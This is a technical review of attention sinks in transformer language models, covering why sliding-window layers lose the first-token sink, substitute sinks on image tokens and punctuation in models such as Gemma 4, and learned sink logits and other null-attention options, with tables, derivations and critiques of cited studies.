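In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the sink in the tokens' vectors instead of the attention weights. They compared a standard-attention transformer, which had a sink, to one trained with a sliding window. According to their main text, a sink token's hidden state (its residual-stream vector) has much higher variance than other tokens' hidden states, and its value vector has much lower variance than theirs. The comparison implies that the first token doesn't show these differences when the model is trained with a window. However, the text doesn't give the window size or any measured values for the two models, so we can't relate the result to a particular window.

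Their appendix contradicts the main text on hidden states. It reports measurements on a short sentence in two models with full attention, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, whose first tokens act as sinks:

| Model | Hidden-state variance, first token | Hidden-state variance, other tokens | Value variance, first token | Value variance, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.078–0.122 | 0.0017 | 0.053–0.176 |
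| BLOOM | 1.38 | 1.53–2.30 | 0.0004 | 0.39–1.20 |

In Fu and colleagues' appendix, the sink token's hidden state has a smaller variance than the others. The variances match each vector's squared length divided by its number of dimensions, so a low variance means a short vector. But Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state was far longer than any other. The two results would be compatible if the appendix describes hidden states after normalisation, which can shrink the few extreme dimensions, but Fu and colleagues do not specify this. The value vectors are a more reliable sign of a sink, since Gu and colleagues found that a sink token's value vector is small, and Fu and colleagues report the same in their main text and appendix.

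### Why the window-edge token makes a poor sink

A model computes the key of token $j$ once, from that token and the text before it. The $w$ queries that can attend to the token all use this key. The token is at the window's edge only for the last of these queries, at position $j+w-1$, so the shared key cannot encode whether the token is at the edge.

Training can't make the token at the window's edge a sink by giving it a key that attracts every query. Such a key would make the token a sink from the moment it entered the window, and every token would need one because every token eventually reaches the edge. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so if all scores rose by the same amount, the weights would not change and no token would stand out.

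Texts made of one repeated token come close to this case, and several models lose their first-token sink on them. When Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B such a text, the value vectors at all positions had a length of about 0.46. In ordinary text, only the first token's value vector was that short, and those of the other tokens had lengths between 2.6 and 4.8.

The value vector raises a similar problem. A sink needs a value close to zero, but a token has only one value per head, which all $w$ queries share. If tokens had near-zero values at the edge of the window, they would also have them at every other distance, and the head could not retrieve information from any token.

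The absolute first token avoids both problems because it differs from the other tokens in a fixed way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives two structural reasons: every later position can attend to the first token, and the first token can attend only to itself. A window removes the first advantage, since at most $w$ queries can attend to any token. But the first token still attends only to itself, while a window-edge token far into the text could attend to a full window of earlier tokens.

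*How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit that uses this difference. The circuit detects position zero and gives the token there a large vector with a fixed direction. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, the sink first appeared in deep layers, but the circuit ended up in the first two layers. No such circuit could mark a token for being at the window's edge, because the token is at the edge only for the query $w-1$ positions later.

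Sinks can form on tokens other than the first if something marks those tokens permanently. When Gu and colleagues placed the same fixed token in second position in all training sequences, 69.03% of heads had a sink there and none had one on the first token. GPT2-XL adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. When they swapped the vectors of the first and fifth positions and used a text of one repeated token, the sink moved to the fifth position, where the sink rate was 57.63%, against 1.44% at the first. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed token attracted the sink near the start of the text, but that from about the 16th position onwards the first token regained it. In each case the mark belongs to the token and is the same for every query, whereas the token at the window's edge changes with the query.

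### What a rotary position code can change

Most current models encode distance with rotary position embeddings. Before the model compares a query with a key, it rotates pairs of their dimensions by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. A head could therefore in principle favour whichever token is $w-1$ positions back, even if nothing in that token's key distinguishes it from the others.

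Suppose a head's queries and keys each have a component that is the same for all tokens. Its contribution to the score at distance $\Delta = t-j$ has the form

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_i a_i \cos(\omega_i \Delta + \varphi_i)$$

where $\omega_i$ is the fixed rotation speed of pair $i$, and training sets the strength $a_i$ and the offset $\varphi_i$. To favour the edge, the sum has to be highest at $\Delta = w-1$.

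With a window of 1,024, the score from a single slow pair can rise steadily from the current token to the edge. But even at a strength of 20, the score about 100 tokens from the edge is only 1 lower than at the edge, so the head would spread its attention over the oldest hundred or so tokens. A faster pair that completes a turn every 63 tokens has a peak only a few tokens wide, but the peak recurs about 16 times within the window. Combining many pairs could leave one sharp peak at the edge, but this would take up dimensions that the head could otherwise use to match content.

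Without a learned offset, the rotary code tends to favour nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a head uses only the slowest pair and its query and key vectors point in nearly the same direction before rotation. The effect is small. At a typical speed of 0.0001 radians per token, a score of 20 falls by about 0.1 across a window of 1,024 tokens, which lowers the attention weight by about 10%.

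Even a sharp peak at the edge would not make the edge token a good sink. The rotation applies to queries and keys but not to values, so the head would write the value of whatever word was there. The head would have a default attention target, but attending to it would not be a no-op. Fu and colleagues conclude from their repeated-word tests that relative position codes shape attention weights without storing positions in the hidden states. If so, the code also does not give the edge token a smaller value.

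The first-token sink can form without a position code. Gu and colleagues trained a full-attention model without one and measured a sink rate of 20.35%, compared with 18.18% for a model with a rotary code.

### How few queries can see the first token

In a text of $n$ tokens that is longer than the window, the share of queries in a local layer that can see the first token is $w/n$:

| Window size | 2,048 tokens of text | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
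|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 25% | 6.3% |

Training with a small window could weaken the sink regardless of how it is measured, because a first-token sink can directly lower the loss only at queries that see the first token. With a window of 64, only 3.1% of queries would see it in the models of Gu and colleagues, which trained on 2,048 tokens at a time. The over-mixing account suggests another reason, since a small window already limits how much each layer mixes. Training models with a fixed window of 128 on sequences of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens would help to separate the two explanations. Each layer would mix at most 128 tokens per query in every model, while the share of queries that see the first token would fall from 100% to 6.3%.

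The relevant length $n$ depends on how developers prepare the training text. They often pack several documents into one sequence. If they also block attention between documents, each document has its own first token and $n$ is the length of the document. Barbero and colleagues found that the sink formed at the first token with every packing strategy they tried.

Models that mix local and global layers may also behave differently from those in the window experiment, which appear to have had a window in every layer. In a mixed model, every query can attend to the first token in the global layers, so there is still strong pressure during training to make that token a sink. Local layers read from the same residual stream, so their first $w$ queries could use the resulting massive activation even if $w$ is small. The finding that the sink disappears at small window sizes may therefore not apply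 to Gemma 3 or gpt-oss.

The calculation also matters for choosing prompts. If a prompt is no longer than the window, every query can attend to the first token, and the sliding-window mask is identical to an ordinary causal mask. Tests with a 60-token prompt in gpt-oss or a 500-token prompt in Gemma 3 therefore show only how the local layers behave when the first token is inside the window. Researchers can't infer from a sink found in these tests how the same heads behave at position 5,000.

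A slightly longer prompt is not much better. With 1,100 tokens in Gemma 3, only 76 queries, or 7%, are beyond the reach of the first token, so an average over the whole prompt would mostly hide their behavior. These later queries make up half of the total only when the prompt is twice as long as the window. Whatever the prompt length, a study needs to report results for queries up to position $w$ separately from those for later queries.

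## Where windowed heads attend once the first token is out of reach

Past position $w$, a query in a local layer can no longer attend to the first token of the sequence. Gu and colleagues found no sink on the token at the window's edge. That leaves four plausible default targets when nothing in the window is relevant to a head: another token that acts as a substitute sink, punctuation and other delimiters, the current token, or roughly even attention across the window.

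Which tokens a head attends to matters because the head writes their value vectors to its output. Most tokens have value vectors with much larger norms than that of a first-token sink.

### Image tokens as substitute sinks

The most detailed measurements come from vision-language models, which turn an image into vectors and place them in the prompt as if they were tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such models. Seven have full attention in every layer. The other three are versions of Gemma 4, in which most layers are local. Each prompt was an image followed by a question about a small object in it.

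In each model, Zhang and colleagues identified a text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. In Gemma 4 it is the marker that opens a turn in the chat format, which comes just after the start marker. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times its even share of the attention on the image.

In Gemma 4's global layers, the text sink is within reach, and no image token takes a large share of attention. In the local layers, the image is long enough to push the text sink outside the attention window. In the local layer with the strongest visual sinks, an average of about three to four image tokens took 63% to 81% of the question's attention to the image. The most-attended image token in that layer never lay on the object the question was about, and replacing the question with a generic prompt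 left the set of sinks in late layers largely unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues shrank the image to test whether its tokens stand in for text that the question cannot attend to. At the standard setting, an image can take up to 1,120 tokens (about 1,080 in practice), and the text before it lies more than one window back from the question. At the 280-token setting (261 in practice), the whole prompt fits inside the window. The table gives percentages of the question's attention, averaged over heads, local layers and 100 images. The column for text after the image is 100% minus the other two shares.

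| Model | Text before the image | Image | Text after the image | Strongest single image token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0 → 38 | 55 → 19 | 45 → 43 | 21 → 7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 → 37 | 51 → 16 | 49 → 47 | 16 → 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0 → 49 | 60 → 14 | 40 → 37 | 10 → 3 |

The share of attention on the text after the image hardly changes, so nearly all of the attention that leaves the image goes to the text before it. That text seems to be only the opening of the chat template, since the image comes first in the user's message. The attention spreads over this opening, and the text sink receives little of it.

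Zhang and colleagues conclude in their main text that the image sinks "stand in for a text-sink the model cannot reach". In the appendix they claim, more cautiously, that the image tokens hold attention that the text would absorb if it were reachable. The second claim fits the data better, because the local layers make little use of the text sink even when it is inside their window.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller setting confounds the experiment by also making the image coarser. It also cuts the number of image tokens to about a quarter, and every token adds a term to the softmax denominator. If an image token had the same average exponentiated score at both sizes, a full-size image would take about 40% of the question's attention in the 12B model, 44% in E4B and 49% in E2B, even with the opening text in reach. The measured shares with that text out of reach are 60%, 51%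 and 55%. The estimate is rough because it applies softmax arithmetic to averages over many heads, but it suggests that much of the drop could come from the token count alone. Keeping the image small and inserting filler text between the opening and the image would separate these effects.

The smaller image also has fewer visual sinks, but the counts are not comparable. To pass the threshold, a token needs about 9% of the attention on the image when there are 1,080 image tokens and 38% when there are 261.

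### What the substitutes write

The values of these image tokens are nothing like those of a first-token sink. For each head, Zhang and colleagues divided the length of the visual sinks' contribution by the length of the whole output:

$$\rho = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j \in S} A_{t,j}\, v_j \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{j} A_{t,j}\, v_j \right\rVert}$$

Here $S$ is the set of visual sinks. The ratio can exceed 1 because the other contributions may partly cancel those of the sinks. They also measured the cosine between the outputs with and without the sinks, which is 1 if removing the sinks leaves the direction unchanged. The table gives the results at the layer where each model's sinks were strongest and omits three full-attention models with few or no visual sinks.

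| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Output ratio, visual sinks | Output ratio, text sink | Cosine with and without visual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
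| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the four full-attention models, the visual sinks take up to 77% of the attention on the image but barely affect the output. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's and point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's. In Gemma 4, visual sinks with similar shares of attention supply most of the output. Removing them from the E2B model leaves an output vector almost at right angles to the original.

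Gemma 4's visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. In E2B they tend to be fairly long, with a sink's value vector shorter than another image token's in only 8% of comparisons. These sinks also have no massive activations, since their residual-stream vectors stay within a factor of two of the median length at every depth.

The text sink has a ratio of 0.38 to 0.66 in the full-attention models even though its value is close to zero, because the ratio compares a contribution with the head's own output, and a resting head's output is small. Since the ratio describes what the output consists of and not its size, it has to be read together with the length of the values. In Gemma 4 the ratio is high and the values are of ordinary length, so a head that falls back on the image sinks writes their content into the question's residual stream, whatever the question is, rather than performing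 a no-op.

Zhang and colleagues go further and say that the model "reads" its image sinks. The output ratio shows that the heads write the sinks' values, but later layers might not use them.

### Do substitute sinks borrow the text sink's key?

If a sink's key works like a bias that attracts every query, as Gu and colleagues suggest, substitute sinks might have keys similar to the text sink's. Zhang and colleagues compared the two after subtracting the mean image key $\bar{k}$, which removes what all image keys have in common:

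$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_{\text{sink}} - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{\text{sink}} - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

In the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks, the sinks' median cosine with the text-sink direction was 0.95 to 1.00. Editing the keys showed that this direction causes the attention. In three of the models, removing it from the visual sinks' keys cut their share of the attention on the image to zero, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. In Pixtral, the keys of image tokens generally point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction still stood out. Setting the component to the median of the image keys reduced the sinks' share there as well. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key brought them 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

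Zhang and colleagues then used the median version in every layer. For each image token whose cosine exceeded 0.5, they set

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m)\,\hat{u}$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key and $m$ is the median of $k_j \cdot \hat{u}$ over the image. In the same four models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The attention on the visual sinks returned to the text sink, which explains why the paper calls it "borrowed".

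In Gemma 4, the same edit left the sinks in place. The largest share of attention on any single image token fell only from 15% to 13% in the 12B model, from 32% to 30% in E4B and from 41% to 39% in E2B. The model's predictions still shifted. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move, was 0.531 in the 12B model, compared with 0.001 to 0.004 in the four full-attention models.

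Zhang and colleagues take this shift as a sign that Gemma 4 depends on its image sinks. The evidence is weak, because the sinks remained after the edit and the edit also altered many tokens that were not sinks. The shift also varied widely between benchmarks. It was at most 0.002 in all three Gemma models on a second set of images, but 0.085 in the 12B model on a higher-resolution version of that set. Zhang and colleagues say they have not found the cause of this difference.

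Key alignment in Gemma 4 also depends on depth. The cosine between the visual sinks' keys and the text sink's key stays below 0.4 in the first quarter of the layers, then settles between 0.5 and 0.8 from the middle of the model onwards. Yet the 12B model has visual sinks from layer 4 on, and the early ones take about as much attention as those in late layers. A token can therefore become a substitute sink before its key resembles the text sink's. Alignment doesn't single out the sinks in later layers either. Zhang and colleagues picked the best-aligned image tokens, taking as many as the image had sinks, and only 61% of them were sinks in the 12B model, 18% in E4B and 7% in E2B. The late-layer evidence comes mainly from the 12B model, because the two smaller models reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer in their last 18 or 20 layers.

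The rise with depth may occur because the global layers pass on the sink's direction. If image tokens attend to the text sink in a global layer, its value enters their residual streams, and the keys in later local layers might inherit part of it. Zhang and colleagues mention that the residual stream may carry the direction up from the global layers, but they did not test this. One test would be to block image tokens from attending to the text sink in the global layers and then measure the alignment in the local layers above.

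These results may not carry over fully to text. In Gemma 3, tokens within the same image can attend to each other in both directions, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*. If Gemma 4 does the same, an image token can attend to later tokens in its image, while a text token can't attend to any later token.

### Punctuation and other delimiters

In text, punctuation is an obvious candidate for a substitute sink. A comma has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so a model could learn to give commas a key that heads attend to when nothing else in the window is relevant. Even a window of 128 tokens usually contains several punctuation marks.

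Fu and colleagues found this pattern in Transformer-XL, a 2019 model that processes text in blocks and lets each block attend to stored vectors from the previous one. Its sinks were on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token. The researchers attribute this to training in blocks, which is plausible because most blocks start in the middle of a text, so the model, much like a local layer, rarely sees the text's first token. However, they show the pattern in an attention map without reporting any attention weights, and they did not compare Transformer-XL with the same model trained without blocks.

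They also did not report the values of Transformer-XL's punctuation tokens, so it is unclear how much its heads output when they attend to punctuation. Punctuation tokens do not always have small values. In their measurements of Qwen3-4B, the values of the three commas in the test sentence had lengths of 2.6, 3.6 and 4.1, similar to those of the surrounding words and far above the first token's 0.46. In BLOOM, the commas' values had lengths of 6.7 to 6.9, compared with 0.15 for the first token. Both models have a first-token sink, so there was little pressure during training to shrink the commas' values.

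A model whose heads attend to punctuation by default could learn smaller value vectors for it, which would probably harm the model less than shrinking the value vectors of words. The model would still lose something if its heads also used full stops to pass on a summary of the sentence, because a near-zero value vector can't carry one. Peng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suppressing sinks away from the start of the input improved performance, which suggests that attention to such tokens is often harmful.

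Delimiters also attract attention in newer models. The text sink in InternVL3-8B, a full-attention model that Zhang and colleagues tested, is a newline in the system prompt. In Gemma 4's local layers, the opening of the chat template received 37% to 49% of the question's attention when it was in reach. The opening probably consists largely of markers and line breaks, but Zhang and colleagues do not break the figure down by token.

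### The current token

The current token is inside every window. A rotary position code makes it easy to target because, without a learned offset, every cosine in the code peaks at distance zero. For example, a pair of dimensions that rotates by one radian per token, with a strength of 20, gives the previous token a score about 9 points below the current one. The same pair nearly returns to its peak six tokens back, so other pairs that rotate at different speeds must suppress that second peak.

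If a head puts all its attention on the current token, its output is

$$h_t = W_O\, v_t = W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_t$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $\hat{x}_t$ is the token's own residual-stream vector after normalisation. The head brings in nothing from other positions, but it still adds a transformed copy of the token's own vector to the residual stream.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) show a head of this kind in Gemma-3-4B. They call the head diagonal because its weights form a diagonal line in an attention map, and they suggest that such a head works as an identity map and is therefore redundant. But the residual stream carries the token's vector forward without the head, and the head's output is added to it. The head would add a plain copy only if $W_O W_V$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, and it would add almost nothing only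 if $W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_t$ were close to zero.

Their experiments do not test the suggestion, because they ranked heads by attention to the start marker. Removing single high-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Removing low-scoring heads, which would include any diagonal ones, had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy, most clearly in Gemma-3-4B.

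Some specialised heads could still use the current token as a default target with little effect on their output. For example, if ordinary tokens have short value vectors in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, the head would write little when it attends to the current token, unless that token is an apostrophe. A head that retrieves many kinds of words can't do this, because it needs informative values for all of them.

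Sok and colleagues also observed that heads tend to keep the same pattern whatever the input. A head that always attends to the current token is doing a fixed computation on it, which is different from attending to it only when nothing else matches.

### A spread over the window

A head can also rest without preferring any token. If all the scores in the window are equal, each token gets a weight of $1/w$ and the head averages their values. To see how large this average is, write each value as $v_j = \mu + \delta_j$, where $\mu$ is the mean value vector and $\delta_j$ is the token's deviation from it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance, meaning the average of $\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2$. The expected squared length of the average is then

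$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j} v_j \right\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{w^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[\delta_i \cdot \delta_j] = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{w}$$

The last step assumes the deviations are independent, so only the $w$ terms with $i = j$ remain, each equal to $\sigma^2$. Peng and colleagues derive a more general version for value vectors of length 1 and any set of weights, with the sum of the squared weights in place of $1/w$.

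The deviations largely cancel out in a big window, but the mean does not shrink at all. The next table gives the approximate length of the average when the typical value has length 1:

| Length of the mean value | $w = 128$ | $w = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.312 | 0.300 |

If the value vectors average to zero, a head that spreads its attention over 128 tokens writes an output about as small as that of a first-token sink. In Fu and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-4B, the first token's value vector was about 11% as long as the median for the other tokens. A window of 4,096 tokens reduces the deviations from the mean by a further factor of 5.7. When the mean is large, the window size makes little difference, and the head writes nearly the same vector every time. This vector can act like a constant bias in later layers, so it may do no harm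 even though it is not small.

Real text violates both of the formula's assumptions. Neighbouring tokens often share a topic, so their deviations are correlated and cancel more slowly, and the scores are never exactly equal. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the sum of the squared weights in a large window is about $e^{s^2}/w$. With $s = 1$, a window of 128 tokens averages only as well as 47 equally weighted tokens, and a window of 4,096 only as well as about 1,500. With $s = 2$, the larger window averages only as well as 75.

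A head could keep its scores close together by producing a very short query. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 3 normalises queries and keys before comparing them. That makes this harder, so a resting head in Gemma 3 would instead need a query nearly at right angles to most keys in its window.

Measurements from the first layer of three Llama models show roughly how much the values cancel in practice. Peng and colleagues removed the start marker and measured the length of the attention output at different positions. By the 65th token, it had fallen to between 68% and 84% of its length at the first. Attention spread evenly over 65 independent values with a mean of zero would have reduced it to 12%, so either the attention was far from even or the values shared a large mean. These are full-attention models, but a 128-token window would also cover all of the first 65 tokens.

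Barbero and colleagues saw smoother attention in Gemma 7B when they removed its start token. This may suggest that heads without a sink spread their attention, but a model trained with windows may behave differently. Sok and colleagues also found broad, even attention, mainly in the lower layers of Gemma-3-4B, and interpreted it as mixing information from across the text. In an attention map, a head that averages recent text for later layers to use looks the same as a head with nothing relevant to attend to.

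### Evidence from text alone

No published study appears to report where the local layers of Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 attend in plain text once the first token has left the window. The attention maps that Sok and colleagues published come close, because they show individual heads in local layers of Gemma-3-4B. To tell which layers are local, we need to know how they number them. Sok and colleagues count heads from zero, since their examples include both head 0 and head 7 in a model with eight heads per layer. If they also count layers from zero, the global layers are numbers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 in their numbering, and all of their examples are in local layers:

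| Pattern | Layer | Head | Type of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token sink | 26 | 0 | Local |
| First-token sink | 31 | 1 | Local |
| Current token | 33 | 7 | Local |
| Broad and even | 2 | 6 | Local |
| Sparse and irregular ("random") | 12 | 7 | Local (global if they count layers from one) |

The maps come from MMLU questions, which Sok and colleagues used without worked examples for their sink scores. Such prompts are nearly always far shorter than Gemma 3's window. The maps therefore show that local layers in a mixed model can have strong first-token sinks while the token is visible, but not where these heads attend later in a long text, after the token has left the window. This seems to conflict with the earlier work that Peng and colleagues cite, in which local layers had no such sink. The two findings would be compatible if the earlier measurements used texts much longer than the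 window.

Sok and colleagues also found that average attention to the start marker fell in all heads as texts grew longer, and fell least in the heads with the highest scores. They call the decline inevitable because attention weights must add up to one. That constraint lowers the average weight per token, but a single token can keep a large share at any length. The ceiling of $w/T$ is a firmer reason for the decline in Gemma 3's local layers. It is 0.25 for a text of 4,096 tokens, the longest in their experiments.

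Their pruning experiments offer a hint of what these heads do in longer texts. They removed the 12.5% of heads with the highest start-marker scores, measured on short prompts. In Gemma-3-4B, average accuracy on eight mostly short benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. On long documents the loss was much greater:

| Model | Multi-document questions (HotpotQA) | Questions about papers (QASPER) | Report summaries (GovReport) |
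|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.071 → 0.048 | 0.101 → 0.063 | 0.270 → 0.140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 → 0.093 | 0.134 → 0.134 | 0.302 → 0.237 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.128 → 0.084 | 0.104 → 0.087 | 0.300 → 0.235 |

Gemma lost 48% of its score on summaries, compared with 22% for each of the two full-attention models, and it also lost the most on questions about papers. We would expect this if many local heads attend mainly to the start marker in short prompts but, once it is outside their window, attend to other tokens and write those tokens' values. These results are far from proof, partly because Gemma-3-4B has only 272 heads, about a quarter as many as either of the other models, so each head may matter more. All three models also scored poorly on these tasks before pruning, and Qwen3-4B lost slightly more than Gemma on the multi-document questions.

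When Peng and colleagues removed the start marker from Mistral-7B-v0.3's input, and with it nearly all of the model's first-position sink, the model's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, while that of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.66 to 2.79. For a windowed head that has learned to attend to the start marker by default, a short text without the marker resembles a position deep in a long text, where the marker is out of reach. The lower loss suggests that Mistral's heads have an alternative to the start-marker sink that works at least as well. Peng and colleagues also suggest this, but they measured attention only to the first position, so they do not identify the alternative.

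*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) measured excess kurtosis in Gemma-3-4B on text of increasing length. Excess kurtosis is higher when a few attention weights are far more extreme than the rest. As the context grew, it rose from 2.70 to 9.12 in Gemma and fell from 2.32 to 0.89 in Llama-3-8B, which has full attention in every layer. The rise in Gemma could reflect local heads concentrating on a few substitute tokens, but the analysis pools all 34 layers, so it can't separate local from global ones. The paper also warns that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to Gemma's sliding windows.

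## Giving windowed heads an explicit way to attend to nothing

The tokens that a local head attends to by default past position $w$ may have value vectors of ordinary length, as Gemma 4's image sinks do. Developers can avoid relying on them by giving each head a null option that does not depend on any token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each head has a learned sink logit, which is included in the softmax with the visible tokens' scores and reduces the attention they receive. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, instead multiplies each head's output by a learned gate.

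### The learned sink logit

Write $z_{t,j}$ for the attention score between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $j$. With a sink logit $s$, the attention weights become

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,j})}{e^{s} + \sum_{i}\exp(z_{t,i})}$$

where the sum covers the tokens in view. Each head has its own $s$, which is the same for every query. The logit has no value vector, so the attention it absorbs adds nothing to the head's output. The weights on the real tokens add up to less than one, which complicates attribution.

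This is equivalent to running ordinary attention and then turning down the volume. Let $\mathrm{LSE}_t$ be the log of the summed exponentials of the visible scores:

$$\mathrm{LSE}_t = \log \sum_{i}\exp(z_{t,i})$$

Ordinary attention would give token $j$ the weight $\tilde{A}_{t,j} = \exp(z_{t,j})/e^{\mathrm{LSE}_t}$. The weight with the sink logit is therefore

$$A_{t,j} = \tilde{A}_{t,j}\cdot\frac{e^{\mathrm{LSE}_t}}{e^{\mathrm{LSE}_t}+e^{s}} = \tilde{A}_{t,j}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s-\mathrm{LSE}_t}} = \sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t - s)\,\tilde{A}_{t,j}$$

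where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The factor is the same for every token, so it moves outside the sum:

$$h_t = \sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t - s)\; W_O\sum_j \tilde{A}_{t,j}\,v_j$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* proves this identity and an approximate version for the first-token sink, in which the first token's score replaces $s$.

The same paper tests how much the first token's small value matters by setting it to zero in Qwen3-8B. When the change applied only to heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, the mean score over nine benchmarks barely changed, from 70.36 to 70.38. When it applied to every head, the mean fell to 64.10 and accuracy on MMLU dropped from 75.42% to 50.27%. These results suggest that heads with a strong sink get almost nothing from the first token's value, while some other heads use it. The paper calls the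 drop from changing every head negligible, which does not fit these figures.

To see the sink logit at work, take a local layer with a window of 128 tokens and set $s = 7$. All tokens have a score of 0 except the best match:

| Score of the best match | LSE | Output scale $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}-s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no match) | 4.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4.99 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 7.11 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 0.99 |

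The head writes about a tenth of what ordinary attention would when there is no match, and almost all of it when there is one match at 12. The output scale is exactly one half when LSE equals $s$, so $s$ acts as a soft threshold for how well the window has to match the query.

With a sink logit, a head can also shrink its output toward zero by lowering every token's score by the same amount. In an ordinary softmax, this would leave the attention weights unchanged. With the sink logit, lowering all 128 scores from 0 to −5 preserves the tokens' relative weights but cuts the output scale from 0.10 to less than 0.001.

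### Why the sink logit suits local layers

A window-edge token makes a poor sink because all the queries that can see it share its key and value. The sink logit avoids this problem because it belongs to the head rather than to a token. It is equally available to the queries at positions 5 and 5,000, and it gets a training signal from every query, not just the few that can see the first token.

Another advantage comes from the limit on the number of visible tokens. Every visible token adds a term to the LSE, so a head with many unmatched tokens in view gets louder even if none of them matches any better. The next table keeps $s = 7$ and gives every token a score of 0:

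| Visible tokens | LSE | Output scale |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.014 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 0.48 |
| 32,768 | 10.40 | 0.97 |

In a global layer with 32,768 tokens in view, this sink logit would barely reduce the head's output. Raising $s$ to about 12.5 would bring the output scale back to about 0.1, but then a match with a score of 12 would raise it only to about 0.4. The head could instead learn to lower its scores for unmatched tokens as the text grows. A first-token sink has the same weakness if its score is constant, but that score depends on the query, so the model can learn to raise it for later queries. The sink logit cannot adapt in this way, but in a local layer it does not need to, because the number of visible tokens stops growing at $w$.

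### Earlier null options

Before gpt-oss, Evan Miller's 2023 essay *Attention Is Off By One* proposed adding a fixed 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head could attend to nothing. Since $e^0 = 1$, this is a sink logit with $s$ fixed at 0. If none of 128 keys matches the query and all of them score 0, the output scale is still 0.99. Reducing it to 0.10 takes scores of −7. A head can lower all its scores at once only if its keys share a component that the query can point away from. A learned $s$ removes the need to lower the scores this way.

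Xiao and colleagues compared two such options while developing StreamingLLM. They pre-trained some small models with a sink whose key and value were both zero, which is equivalent to Miller's proposal, and others with a trainable sink token at the start of every training text. Models with the zero sink still relied partly on other initial tokens. For models with the trainable token, keeping that single token in the cache was enough for stable streaming.

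A dedicated sink token still has a position, however. StreamingLLM keeps it in the cache permanently, but in a model trained with a plain sliding window, it would leave the window after $w$ tokens like any other first token unless the developers exempted it from the mask.

Gu and colleagues worked out whether the key or the value of a sink token matters. They trained small full-attention models in which each head had an extra learned key and value that didn't come from any token in the text. Other models had only the extra key, with its value fixed at zero, or only an extra value added to the output. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink on the added key or on the first token.

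| What each head gets | Sink on the added key | Sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| A sink token before the text | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| An extra key and value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| An extra key with a value of zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| An extra value only | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

Adding a key moves the sink even without an added value, which has no effect by itself. An added key also attracts four times as many heads as the first token did in the unmodified model. This may be because a model can more easily learn to use a null option that is there from the beginning than form one from the first token, whose key has to attract queries while its value shrinks.

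The models with an extra key had no massive activations, while in those with a sink token, the extreme values moved to that token's residual stream. A null option that exists only inside the attention layer therefore removes the need for an extreme vector in the residual stream. When Gu and colleagues removed the added parameters after training, no first-token sink replaced them and performance fell sharply. The models depended on the added option, much as Llama 2 depends on its first tokens.

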